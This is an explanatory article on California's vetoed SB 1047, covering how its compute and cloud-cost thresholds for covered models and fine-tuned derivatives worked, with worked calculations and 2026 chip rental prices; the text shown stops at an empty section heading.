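# Covered models, covered model derivatives and developers: who and what California's SB 1047 would have regulated

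## The bill, and how training and fine-tuning are measured

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was a bill that would have put safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models, but it never became law. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, and three other senators were coauthors. Its sponsors (in California, the outside groups that campaign for a bill alongside its author) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office.

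Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Its wording then changed considerably, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between 20 March and 22 August. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. The Senate followed on 29 August, by a vote of 29 to 9 according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office. The final text is the enrolled bill of 3 September, which reached Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Crowell & Moring, *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, 2024), so it never took effect. His objections included the bill's sorting of models by size and cost.

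Nearly every duty in the bill attached to a "covered model", to a derivative of one, or to its developer. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol, publishing a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill used that term for mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and comparable harms of the kinds it listed, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The operator of a large computing cluster would also have had duties when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model.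 It would have had to record who the customer was and how they paid, and assess whether they meant to train one. For a violation that did actual harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have fined a developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation, which is $10 million and then $30 million if that computing cost $100 million.

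The first of these duties applied before training began, so a developer needed to work out the size of the run in advance. This calculation requires some technical terms and a little arithmetic.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A modern AI model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that help determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets their values. To train a language model, the developer starts with weights that are close to random and runs text through the model as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Software compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a large model, this continues for trillions of tokens over weeks or months. The bill used the phrase "initial training" without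 defining it. The phrase would ordinarily mean this first long run, but the bill's definition of a developer extended it to include very large fine-tuning runs.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Someone who has the weights trains the model on additional data, such as a hospital's radiology reports or a few thousand examples of good answers to customers, which changes the weights, usually only slightly. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of arithmetic as the original training, so both can be measured in the same unit. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its weights, people other than the original developer can fine-tune a copy without telling anyone.

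The bill had a wider term, "post-training modification", for any change to a trained model's capabilities. Fine-tuning is one such change. Giving the model access to a web browser or a private database is another, and so is stripping out its safeguards against misuse or building it into a larger program. (AI engineers use "post-training" more narrowly, mostly for the rounds of fine-tuning that a developer carries out before release. The bill's phrase had no such limit, and took in whatever other people did to the model later.)

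Connecting a model to a web browser does not change its weights or add to the count of training operations, even if the model can then do much more. A threshold based on that count can therefore cover heavy fine-tuning but not added tools.

### Counting operations

An operation is one integer or floating-point calculation, such as a single multiplication or addition. (Floating-point is the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part.) Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Engineers abbreviate the unit as FLOP, for floating-point operation. The bill's main threshold was 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

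Counting operations requires some conventions. AI chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. *Estimation*, the research organisation Epoch AI's account of how it measures models for its public database, counts that step as two operations, in line with how chipmakers usually state speeds. Operations also differ in precision, because developers can train with numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and the shorter formats involve less work per calculation. *Measuring Training Compute*, advice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends counting every operation the same regardless of precision, though it acknowledges that the underlying workload may differ. The European Commission (2025) adopted the same rule in its guidelines on the European Union's AI Act. SB 1047's definition did not distinguish between levels of precision either, so an 8-bit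 multiplication would presumably have counted the same as a 32-bit one.

Nobody tallies 10^26 calculations one by one. Developers and outside analysts estimate the total, usually in one of two ways. The first starts from the design of the model and the amount of data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. As a token passes forward through the model, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

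Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^26 operations

That is just over the bill's threshold. For comparison, the European Commission calculates that training a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth as many.

The bill's threshold for fine-tuning was 3 × 10^25 operations. By the same formula, someone fine-tuning the 500-billion-parameter model would need to train it on 10 trillion tokens to reach it. A more ordinary job of 100 million tokens would take 3 × 10^20 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

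The rule of six holds for dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, and for these Epoch AI counts only the active weights. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, would need only about 1.05 × 10^25 operations to train on the same 35 trillion tokens. That is a tenth of the compute needed for the dense model in the example, even though this model has twice as many weights.

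The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach. Utilisation is always well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent.

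Suppose a developer runs 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 120 days, which is 10,368,000 seconds. The European Commission takes the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second. With utilisation at 40 percent:

25,000 × 10,368,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.03 × 10^26 operations

The run is again just over the threshold, but the result depends heavily on utilisation. Over the same 120 days, the same chips would perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations at 30 percent utilisation, which is under the threshold, and about 1.3 × 10^26 at 50 percent, which is over it. A developer can read its utilisation from its logs once the run has started, but before then it has to guess, as an outsider does throughout. Peak speed also needs care because it depends on the number format as well as the chip.

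For this reason Epoch AI prefers the first method whenever it knows enough about the model and its data. The European Commission accepts either method if, in the provider's best judgement, the estimate is within 30 percent of the true value. That is accurate enough for most models, because they are far from any threshold, but it would not show whether the two examples here are above or below 10^26.

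### A total, not a speed

FLOP and FLOPS are easy to confuse. FLOP is an amount of calculation, while FLOPS, or FLOP/s, is usually a speed, the number of operations per second. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, confused the two in its summary of the passed bill, where it gave the threshold for covered models as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second". Reaching that speed would take roughly a hundred billion H100 chips running at full capacity, so the bill would have covered no models under that reading.

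The slip is easy to make because the bill used both kinds of quantity a few lines apart. It measured covered models by total training operations and computing clusters by operations per second. A cluster's connected machines had to have a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that size would reach the covered-model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At 40 percent utilisation it would need about 29 days.

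### The federal precedent and the four numbers

Both figures came from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), which directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. Until the Secretary set technical criteria, the requirement was to apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and to any cluster in a single data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second. Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047's final text had no equivalent of this lower threshold,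 but it added a cost test, which the federal reporting threshold lacked. Companies over the federal threshold had to give the government information, while those over California's would also have had a duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms.

The federal threshold ended on 20 January 2025, less than four months after Newsom's veto, when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order through his administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide which models the order would cover.

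SB 1047 set one pair of thresholds for new models and a lower pair for models made by fine-tuning a covered model. To count as a covered model before 2027, a model had to meet both thresholds in its row. The dollar thresholds applied to the cost of computing, which the developer reasonably assessed using average cloud prices at the start of the run.

| How the developer made the model | Compute test | Cost test |
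|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million |
| Fine-tuning a covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | More than $10 million |

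## The compute test: more than 10^26 operations

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set out the compute test for new models in section 22602(e). Until 2027, a new AI model would have been covered if it was "trained using" an amount of computing "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" and that computing cost more than $100 million.

The test would have applied to models regardless of their purpose. The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, so a weather or protein model would have counted if its training was large enough.

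The words "trained using" limited the count to operations used in training. Operations used to run a finished model did not count, although a popular chatbot can use more of them answering questions over its lifetime than its developer used to train it. The bill did not define training. It defined fine-tuning and post-training modification, but only as changes to a covered model or a derivative of one.

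To be covered, a model had to be trained with "greater than" 10^26 operations. The wording for fine-tuned models was "equal to or greater than", but the difference hardly matters, because no real training run will use exactly the threshold number. The bill counted "integer or floating-point" operations, the same wording as Biden's executive order. Chips can do some of the work of training in integer formats, so if the definition had mentioned only floating-point operations, a developer could have lowered its count by switching formats. Presumably the two kinds are added together, so 6 × 10^25 of each would make 1.2 × 10^26.

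Wiener defended 10^26 as a number just beyond the models of the day, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April. The largest models had used only about 10^25 operations, and safety tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities. Substantially larger models might have such capabilities, so Wiener thought it prudent to start testing above 10^26. Many people dispute that compute is a good sign of danger. Even if it is, a fixed number goes out of date as developers learn to get the same performance from less computing.

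### The "similar performance" wording

Early versions of the bill dealt with this by covering some models for their performance. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It would also have covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly to those models on the usual benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. A model below the relevant threshold on one benchmark would still have qualified if it had "otherwise similar general capability".

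Read literally, the words "in 2024" would have excluded a model trained with 10^27 operations in 2025 from the compute test, so the bill could have covered it only through the performance wording. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the words had stayed in by accident during earlier amendments and that Wiener had agreed to remove them.

By 20 March Wiener had rewritten the performance wording, and the new version lasted until June. It covered a model trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks of general performance. The year was deliberate here because it fixed the standard of comparison.

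As an illustration, if better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance every year, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would take 5 × 10^25 operations in 2025, 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2028. The effective threshold would have fallen at the same pace without anyone amending the law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the purpose was to keep models powerful enough to cause critical harms within the bill as training became more efficient.

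A threshold that keeps falling will eventually catch ordinary models. At this stage, the bill let developers exempt such models through a "limited duty exemption". Before training, a developer could claim it by showing that the new model would score lower than a comparison model on every relevant benchmark and have no greater general capability. The comparison model had to be either already exempt or an uncovered model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought this handled false positives very well, because a developer behind the frontier only had to point that out.

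Opponents objected that nobody could tell which models the performance wording covered. In SIIA's *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), a letter of 8 May, ten trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce wrote that there was "little to no certainty" about what it meant in practice. *Block SB 1047*, an essay against the bill, complained that the benchmarks were unspecified. The California Senate Judiciary Committee shared the concern and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. According to Wiener, the largest existing models were about a tenth of the threshold size, so in the spring of 2024 the wording required comparison with a model that nobody was known to have trained.

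The trade groups also warned that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. This is a reasonable complaint about a fixed number, but the performance wording was meant to solve that problem, and without it the bill would have gone out of date sooner.

Critics also feared that the bill would come to cover smaller and smaller models, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that broadly backed the bill, also recommended dropping the performance wording and keeping only the 10^26 threshold. It argued that a plain number would cause less fear and doubt, and that developers can game benchmarks. It also argued that a fixed threshold would keep the bill's duties on models that were expensive to train, because computing gets cheaper more slowly than algorithms improve. If the performance wording stayed,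 the essay recommended tying it to the best performance that 2024 methods could achieve with 10^26 operations, so that one badly trained model could not set a low bar.

In the California Legislature's text of 5 June, Wiener kept the 10^26 threshold, removed the performance comparison with 2024 and added the cost condition. Zvi Mowshowitz called this "The Big Flip", because a law that would have grown stricter over time would now grow weaker. He still hoped the practical effect would be small, since the biggest models would soon be well past the new threshold.

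Without the performance wording, the final text could miss capable models trained with less compute. A model trained in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations might have outperformed any model trained with 10^26 in 2024, yet its developer would have had no duties. *Thoughts on SB 1047* accepted this risk as a reasonable trade-off, while acknowledging that better algorithms might one day give 10^25 models hazardous capabilities. The California Assembly's privacy committee also thought this possible in its June analysis. Its solution was to let a state body change the threshold from 2027, but officials would have had to notice the problem and issue a regulation, whereas under the performance wording the test would have adjusted automatically.

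The same committee removed the limited duty exemption. If the bill had still contained the performance wording then, the developer of every model that matched the 2024 standard would have owed the full set of duties, however ordinary such models had become. The wide definition made sense only with an easy exemption, so I would not count dropping that definition as purely a loss for safety.

### Which operations counted as training

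The final text did not specify whether borderline operations counted as part of a training run. One sensible reading is that "trained using" covered only the operations that shaped the finished model's weights, though this leaves some cases less clear than others.

Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations on a run that goes wrong, discards the weights and starts again with a run of 8 × 10^25. The two runs total 1.2 × 10^26, but the count should be 8 × 10^25 because nothing from the failed run survives in the model. If the developer instead resumes from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the trouble, the operations up to the checkpoint count, but those between the checkpoint and the failure do not. The bill's wording does not rule out a stricter reading, under which all of these operations count because the developer used them to produce the model.

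In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first long run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but neither stage is over it alone. Both stages probably counted, because reinforcement learning changes the weights and the compute test referred to a model "trained", not "initially trained". The developer also could not have called this stage fine-tuning, since the bill's definition of fine-tuning applied only to models that were already covered and their derivatives. However, the duties and the definition of a developer both referred to initial training, which could mean the first run alone. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, expressly includes reinforcement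 learning.

Even if reinforcement learning counted toward the threshold, it is unclear how much of its computing did. Much of that computing goes into generating attempts, which does not itself change any weights. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and learning from one takes about six. A developer that generates four tokens for each one it learns from spends about eight operations per weight on generation and six on learning. Leaving out generation would cut the count for this stage by more than half.

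Synthetic data raises nearly the same question. This is training material that another model has written. If a dense model with a trillion weights writes 10 trillion tokens, that takes 2 × 10^25 operations:

2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25

A new model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train would pass the threshold only if the operations used to generate its training text also counted and exceeded 10^25. The more natural reading excludes them, because they produced the data and not the weights. But generating training text is much like generating attempts during reinforcement learning, and it would be odd for the answer to depend on whether the developer generated the text before or during the training run.

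Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, is an easier case under the final text. Training a model with 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly one percent of the threshold. The larger model may have taken 3 × 10^26, but those operations set its own weights, so the small model would have escaped the compute test even if it had picked up much of the larger one's ability. The February wording could have caught the small model, because expected performance counted however the developer achieved it. The March version might not have, since it covered only models whose own training compute was large enough for people to expect such performance.

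Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights, which takes hardly any computing. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, trains three copies of it further with 10^25 operations each, and merges the results. Counting the base and only one copy's further training gives 9 × 10^25 operations. Counting the base and all three later runs gives 1.1 × 10^26, which seems the better count because all of that training shaped the merged weights. The bill's final text had no rule for counting a merged model's operations.

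The most awkward case is an open-weight model that one company trains with 7 × 10^25 operations and another trains further with 5 × 10^25. The lower threshold for fine-tuning did not apply, because the base model was not a covered model. But the finished weights reflect 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the result looks like a covered model under the main test. A developer was a person who trained a model using "a sufficient quantity of computing power", and neither company did that alone, so the model may have had no developer to carry out the bill's duties.

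Wiener's August amendments addressed a similar problem for fine-tuning. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained that only a person's own fine-tuning would count towards the threshold, because people often cannot know how much fine-tuning an open model received before its release. Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, expected common-law rules to stop people from coordinating their runs to evade the threshold. By analogy, the second company would not have had to count the first company's operations. Companies that planned the split together would have had a weaker case for counting their operations separately, because the bill defined a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert".

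### Forecasting the total before training

A developer would also have had to decide how to count operations before training began, because the bill's first duties applied then. A model would pass the compute test only near the end of training, so the developer would have had to forecast the total, including any later reinforcement learning that counted.

The limited duty exemption had required developers to judge a model's capabilities before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, as the Assembly's privacy committee reported when it abolished the exemption. Compute is easier to predict than capabilities, since the developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data. The August amendments also eased the early duties. According to Calvin, developers would have had to record their specific tests before release, rather than set them out before training.

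Plans change, though. Suppose a developer intends to train a dense model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

The developer plans no further training, so it expects to finish 10 percent below the threshold and does not prepare a safety protocol. On 25,000 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation, the run takes about 105 days. The model is still improving at the end, so the developer adds 5 trillion tokens, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26 operations. The run crosses the threshold on about day 117, 12 days into the extension. In this example, the computing also costs enough to meet the other condition.

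The deadline for the first duties had passed on the first day of training, when the developer had no reason to think they applied. A court could hold that the developer broke the law once the total passed 10^26, but that would punish the developer for an honest forecast. Or it could hold that the duties never applied, because initial training began before anyone planned a covered model. Developers could then avoid the early duties by planning small and extending later. A better solution would be to require compliance before the extension, when the developer first expected to cross the line, but the final text did not do this. It mentioned the developer's reasonable assessment only for cost, not for the number of operations. By contrast, the section on computing clusters depended on whether a customer "intends" to train a covered model.

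The gap was narrower than it looks, because the duties tied to release would have applied to the developer anyway, and missing the early deadline would not by itself have led to a fine. Fines required actual harm or an imminent threat. A cautious developer planning a run of 9 × 10^25 operations would still have been wise to write the protocol first or to stop at 33 trillion tokens.

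## The cost test: $100 million and $10 million at cloud prices

Under the California Legislature's final text, a model had to meet both a compute test and a cost test to be covered. The cost threshold was $100 million for new models and $10 million for fine-tuned ones. A new model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations on expensive rented chips might cost $190 million, but it would not be covered because it used too few operations. One trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on cheap rented chips would meet the compute test but might cost only $97 million, which is below the cost threshold.

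### What the developer had to price

The phrase "the cost of which" referred to the quantity of computing power, so the calculation left out salaries, data licences and office rent. Press reports of what a model cost often include some of these, so a model reported to cost $100 million could fall well short of that under the bill. Operations that did not count towards the compute test, such as those in an abandoned run, presumably did not count towards the cost either.

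The price was the average market price of cloud compute, meaning what companies charge to rent out chips in their data centres. What the developer itself paid did not matter. Cloud companies rent chips by the hour and do not sell operations, so the developer had to convert one into the other:

cost = (operations ÷ useful operations per chip-hour) × price per chip-hour

Useful operations per hour depend on utilisation, so a developer's efficiency affected the calculated cost. On H100 chips at $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $185 million at 30 percent utilisation and $111 million at 50 percent. A more efficient developer could therefore stay below $100 million with a run that would have put a less efficient one above it. The bill did not specify whether to use the developer's own utilisation or a typical figure.

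The cost test used cloud prices at the start of training. The Legislature's text of 5 June 2024 had referred to prices "at the time of training", which is vague for a run that lasts four months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, includes the change to "start" among its amendments. The new wording would have let a developer determine the price on the first day and ignore later changes. The section on fines kept "at the time of training" and did not mention the developer's own assessment, so a court setting a fine might have priced the same computing differently.

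The definition used the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A developer that used a published price index and kept a record of its calculations would probably have been safe, even if another index gave a higher figure. Treating the lowest available price as the average would have been harder to defend. But only developers of covered models would have had to send compliance statements to the Attorney General, so a developer that estimated its cost at $98 million would not routinely have had to show the estimate to anyone.

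From 1 January 2026 the dollar amounts would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. If consumer prices rose 3 percent a year, the first adjustment would have taken $100 million to $103 million and the second to $106.09 million. The rounding is much finer than the cost estimates, which can be off by tens of millions of dollars. Each adjustment would have used the index for the year that had ended the day before, and that figure takes time to publish, so a developer starting a run in the first days of January would have had to guess the new threshold.

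The index tracks the prices of things like rent, food and petrol, so it would have preserved the general buying power of $100 million without following the price of computing. The clause applied only to the definition of a covered model, so the $10 million figure repeated in the definition of a derivative would not have risen with inflation.

### Why Wiener added the dollar amounts

Wiener announced the $100 million condition at a town hall before the June amendments. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to *Wiener*, Transformer's news report on the event. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, described the targets as "an extraordinarily small number of companies" that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

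A compute threshold alone might not have kept start-ups outside the bill for long. If the price of computing fell to a tenth of its level, a run of 10^26 operations that used to cost $139 million would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. With the cost test, cheaper computing could not bring them within the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed, in answering the bill's critics, that only the Legislature could change the dollar figure.

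The test was an imperfect way to exempt start-ups, though, because it ignored a company's age, staff and revenue. A two-year-old company with a billion dollars from investors could spend $100 million on one training run. One of the world's largest technology companies would have had no duties for a model that cost $90 million.

In June the fine-tuning threshold still had no dollar amount. Wiener added the $10 million in August, and Calvin described it as a "permanent" threshold to protect people who build on open-weight models. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold for fine-tuning. If it had lowered that threshold far enough, a university or small company adapting an open-weight model might have become a developer with a full set of duties. The $10 million floor ruled that out because the agency could not change it.

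### The break-even price

Dividing each dollar amount by its number of operations shows when the cost test would have made a difference:

$100 million ÷ 10^26 operations = $1 per 10^18 operations

$10 million ÷ (3 × 10^25) operations ≈ $0.33 per 10^18 operations

When computing costs more than $1 per 10^18 operations, any new model that passes the compute test also passes the cost test. Below $1, some new models pass the compute test but fail the cost test. For fine-tuning, the price has to fall to a third of that level before the cost test excludes any models, because the bill set the fine-tuning thresholds at 30 percent of the operations required for a new model but only 10 percent of the dollars.

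An H100 running at about 40 percent utilisation does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. Training a new model with 10^26 operations therefore takes about 69.4 million chip-hours, and fine-tuning one with 3 × 10^25 takes about 20.8 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the runs cost about $139 million and $42 million. The training run would reach the $100 million threshold at $1.44 per chip-hour, and the fine-tuning run would reach the $10 million threshold at $0.48.

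If an H100 rents for $1 an hour, 10^26 operations cost $69 million, and training a new model costs $100 million only at 1.44 × 10^26 operations. At that price, the cost test in effect raises the compute threshold by 44 percent. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations still costs $21 million, which is above the $10 million threshold, so the compute test still determines whether a fine-tuned model is covered.

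Faster chips have higher break-even prices. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100 and H200, peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the same 16-bit format. At 40 percent utilisation it does 3.24 × 10^18 operations an hour, so its break-even prices are $3.24 for a new model and $1.08 for a fine-tuned one. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so its break-even prices match the H100's.

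### Prices in 2026

The bill's formula used the price of renting chips, which is easy to confuse with the price customers pay for each token a model processes. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that chip rental prices rose in 2026 while the price per token fell sharply.

That price had been low enough for the cost test to matter. In June, the Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) that the B200's hourly rent was rising from $2.63 to $5.10, and that one-year leases on the H100 had also risen steeply. Chips usually get cheaper as they age, but in September, 정 reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) that rent for the H100, which went on sale in 2022, had risen 22 percent in a month because buyers could not get enough newer chips. The article used prices from Ornn, a platform for trading computing.

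Later figures come from *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, October 2026) and *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 5 December 2026). The second, a Ukrainian article, compares Ornn's B200 price with that of SemiAnalysis, a research firm. The table applies the formula to these prices, assuming 16-bit training at 40 percent utilisation.

| Chip and price measure | Price per hour | 10^26 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations | Source |
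|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, before the rise reported in June | $2.63 | $81 million | $24 million | 中财网 |
| B200, after that rise | $5.10 | $157 million | $47 million | 中财网 |
| H100, one-year lease before the rise | $1.70 | $118 million | $35 million | 中财网 |
| H100, one-year lease after the rise | $2.35 | $163 million | $49 million | 中财网 |
| H100, September | $3.28 | $228 million | $68 million | 정 |
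| H200, September | $4.56 | $317 million | $95 million | 정 |
| B200, September | $6.75 | $208 million | $63 million | 정 |
| H100, October, actual transactions | $2.74 | $190 million | $57 million | EconoTimes |
| H100, October, advertised prices | $3.53 | $245 million | $74 million | EconoTimes |
| B200, December, SemiAnalysis | $6.62 | $204 million | $61 million | Сизов |
| B200, December, Ornn | $8.92 | $275 million | $83 million | Сизов |

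Only the first row is below $100 million. At $2.63 an hour, a developer training on B200s would have needed about 1.23 × 10^26 operations before the bill covered its model. At every other price in the table, the compute test determines whether a new model is covered, and a model just over 10^26 operations would cost between about $120 million and $320 million. No fine-tuning figure is close to $10 million. Inflation adjustments of a few percent would not change these results.

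The cost also depends on which chip is priced. In the three September rows, which come from one source on one day, 10^26 operations cost $208 million on B200s and $317 million on H200s. A developer would naturally have used the price of the chips it was training on, but the bill referred only to "cloud compute", which could also mean an average across all chips. For now the choice doesn't matter, because every option is above $100 million.

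### Where the formula gives less certain answers

Several large developers train in their own data centres instead of renting chips. If such a company calculates that an H100 costs it $1 an hour to own and run, its cost for 10^26 operations is $69 million. Under the bill, the cost would have been based on the market rent. At $2 an hour, that came to $139 million, so the model would have been covered. This rule seems sensible, because otherwise coverage would have depended on how the company spread the purchase price of its chips over the years, which it largely controls.

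Developers that sign contracts for several years pay much less per hour. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared revenue per megawatt of data-centre capacity and found that contracts of five years or more brought in between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price. The bill used the market average, so a developer's own discount was irrelevant, but the bill did not say whether that average included long contracts. Applying the same discount to the lower December price for the B200 would bring the cost of 10^26 operations down to between $50 million and $95 million, below the $100 million threshold. This comparison is rough because the contracts cover different chips and may date from before the price rise.

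The average is probably better read as covering prices for computing that a customer could rent when training started. The words "at the start of training" support this reading, and a four-month run doesn't need a five-year contract. But a developer whose training cost was near the threshold would have had good reason to argue for the other reading, and the words "reasonably assessed" might have been broad enough to allow it.

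**Chips that nobody rents out.** Some companies design AI chips and keep them for their own use, so those chips have no hourly market price. Because the bill priced a quantity of computing power, the developer could presumably have worked out what the same number of operations would cost on chips that cloud companies do rent. In September, 10^18 operations cost a little over $2 on a B200 and more than $3 on an H200. The developer would have had to justify which rented chip it chose for the comparison, and whether it used the utilisation of its own chips or of the rented ones.

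Even at late 2026 prices, the cost test could have decided whether a model trained at low precision was covered. The H100 and B200 can perform 8-bit operations at about twice their 16-bit speed. The compute test presumably counted an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a run of 10^26 operations would have needed half the chip-hours with no change in its operation count. Halving the chip-hours doubles the break-even prices for new models, to $2.88 per chip-hour on an H100 and $6.48 on a B200.

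In October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour at the transaction price and $3.53 at the advertised price. With 8-bit training at 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations would have cost about $95 million at the transaction price and $123 million at the advertised one. Either could reasonably be called a market price, so a developer could have avoided the bill's duties by using the lower one. I think the transaction price fits the words "market price" better, because it is what buyers paid. On a B200 in December, the same number of operations would have cost $102 million or $138 million, both above the $100 million threshold.

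Real training runs are unlikely to get the full saving, because developers usually keep some calculations in 16-bit or higher precision and because faster arithmetic leaves the chips waiting for data more of the time.

### When the price changes before training starts

A developer plans a large run months in advance, and chip rents can change a lot in that time. A run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations on B200s costs $89 million at $2.63 per chip-hour, so the developer plans without a safety protocol. If the rent reaches $5.10 by the first day of the run, the cost is $173 million and the model is covered. The developer then has to rush to meet the duties that apply before training, delay the run, or cut it to 10^26 operations or fewer.

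A fall in prices can bring a planned model below the $100 million threshold. SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11 at the end of November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The same percentage cut would reduce a planned cost of $130 million to $92 million, and the developer would no longer owe the duties it had prepared for. A developer might also delay a training run in the hope of such a fall, although idle chips and a late model would normally cost it more than a safety protocol.

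These swings would have had little to do with how dangerous a model was. If two companies had trained identical models a few months apart, the bill could have covered one and not the other because cloud prices differed on the days they started. This is a weakness of the cost test, but it would have affected only runs close to the threshold. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would have cost about $400 million even at the B200's lowest price in the table.

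The direction of prices at the end of 2026 is unclear. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips in late November. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 on 28 November, higher than the week before. In the article by Сизов, an Ornn executive called the recent dip small and a one-off, and both B200 indexes stood well above their levels three months earlier.

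### Mowshowitz's prediction

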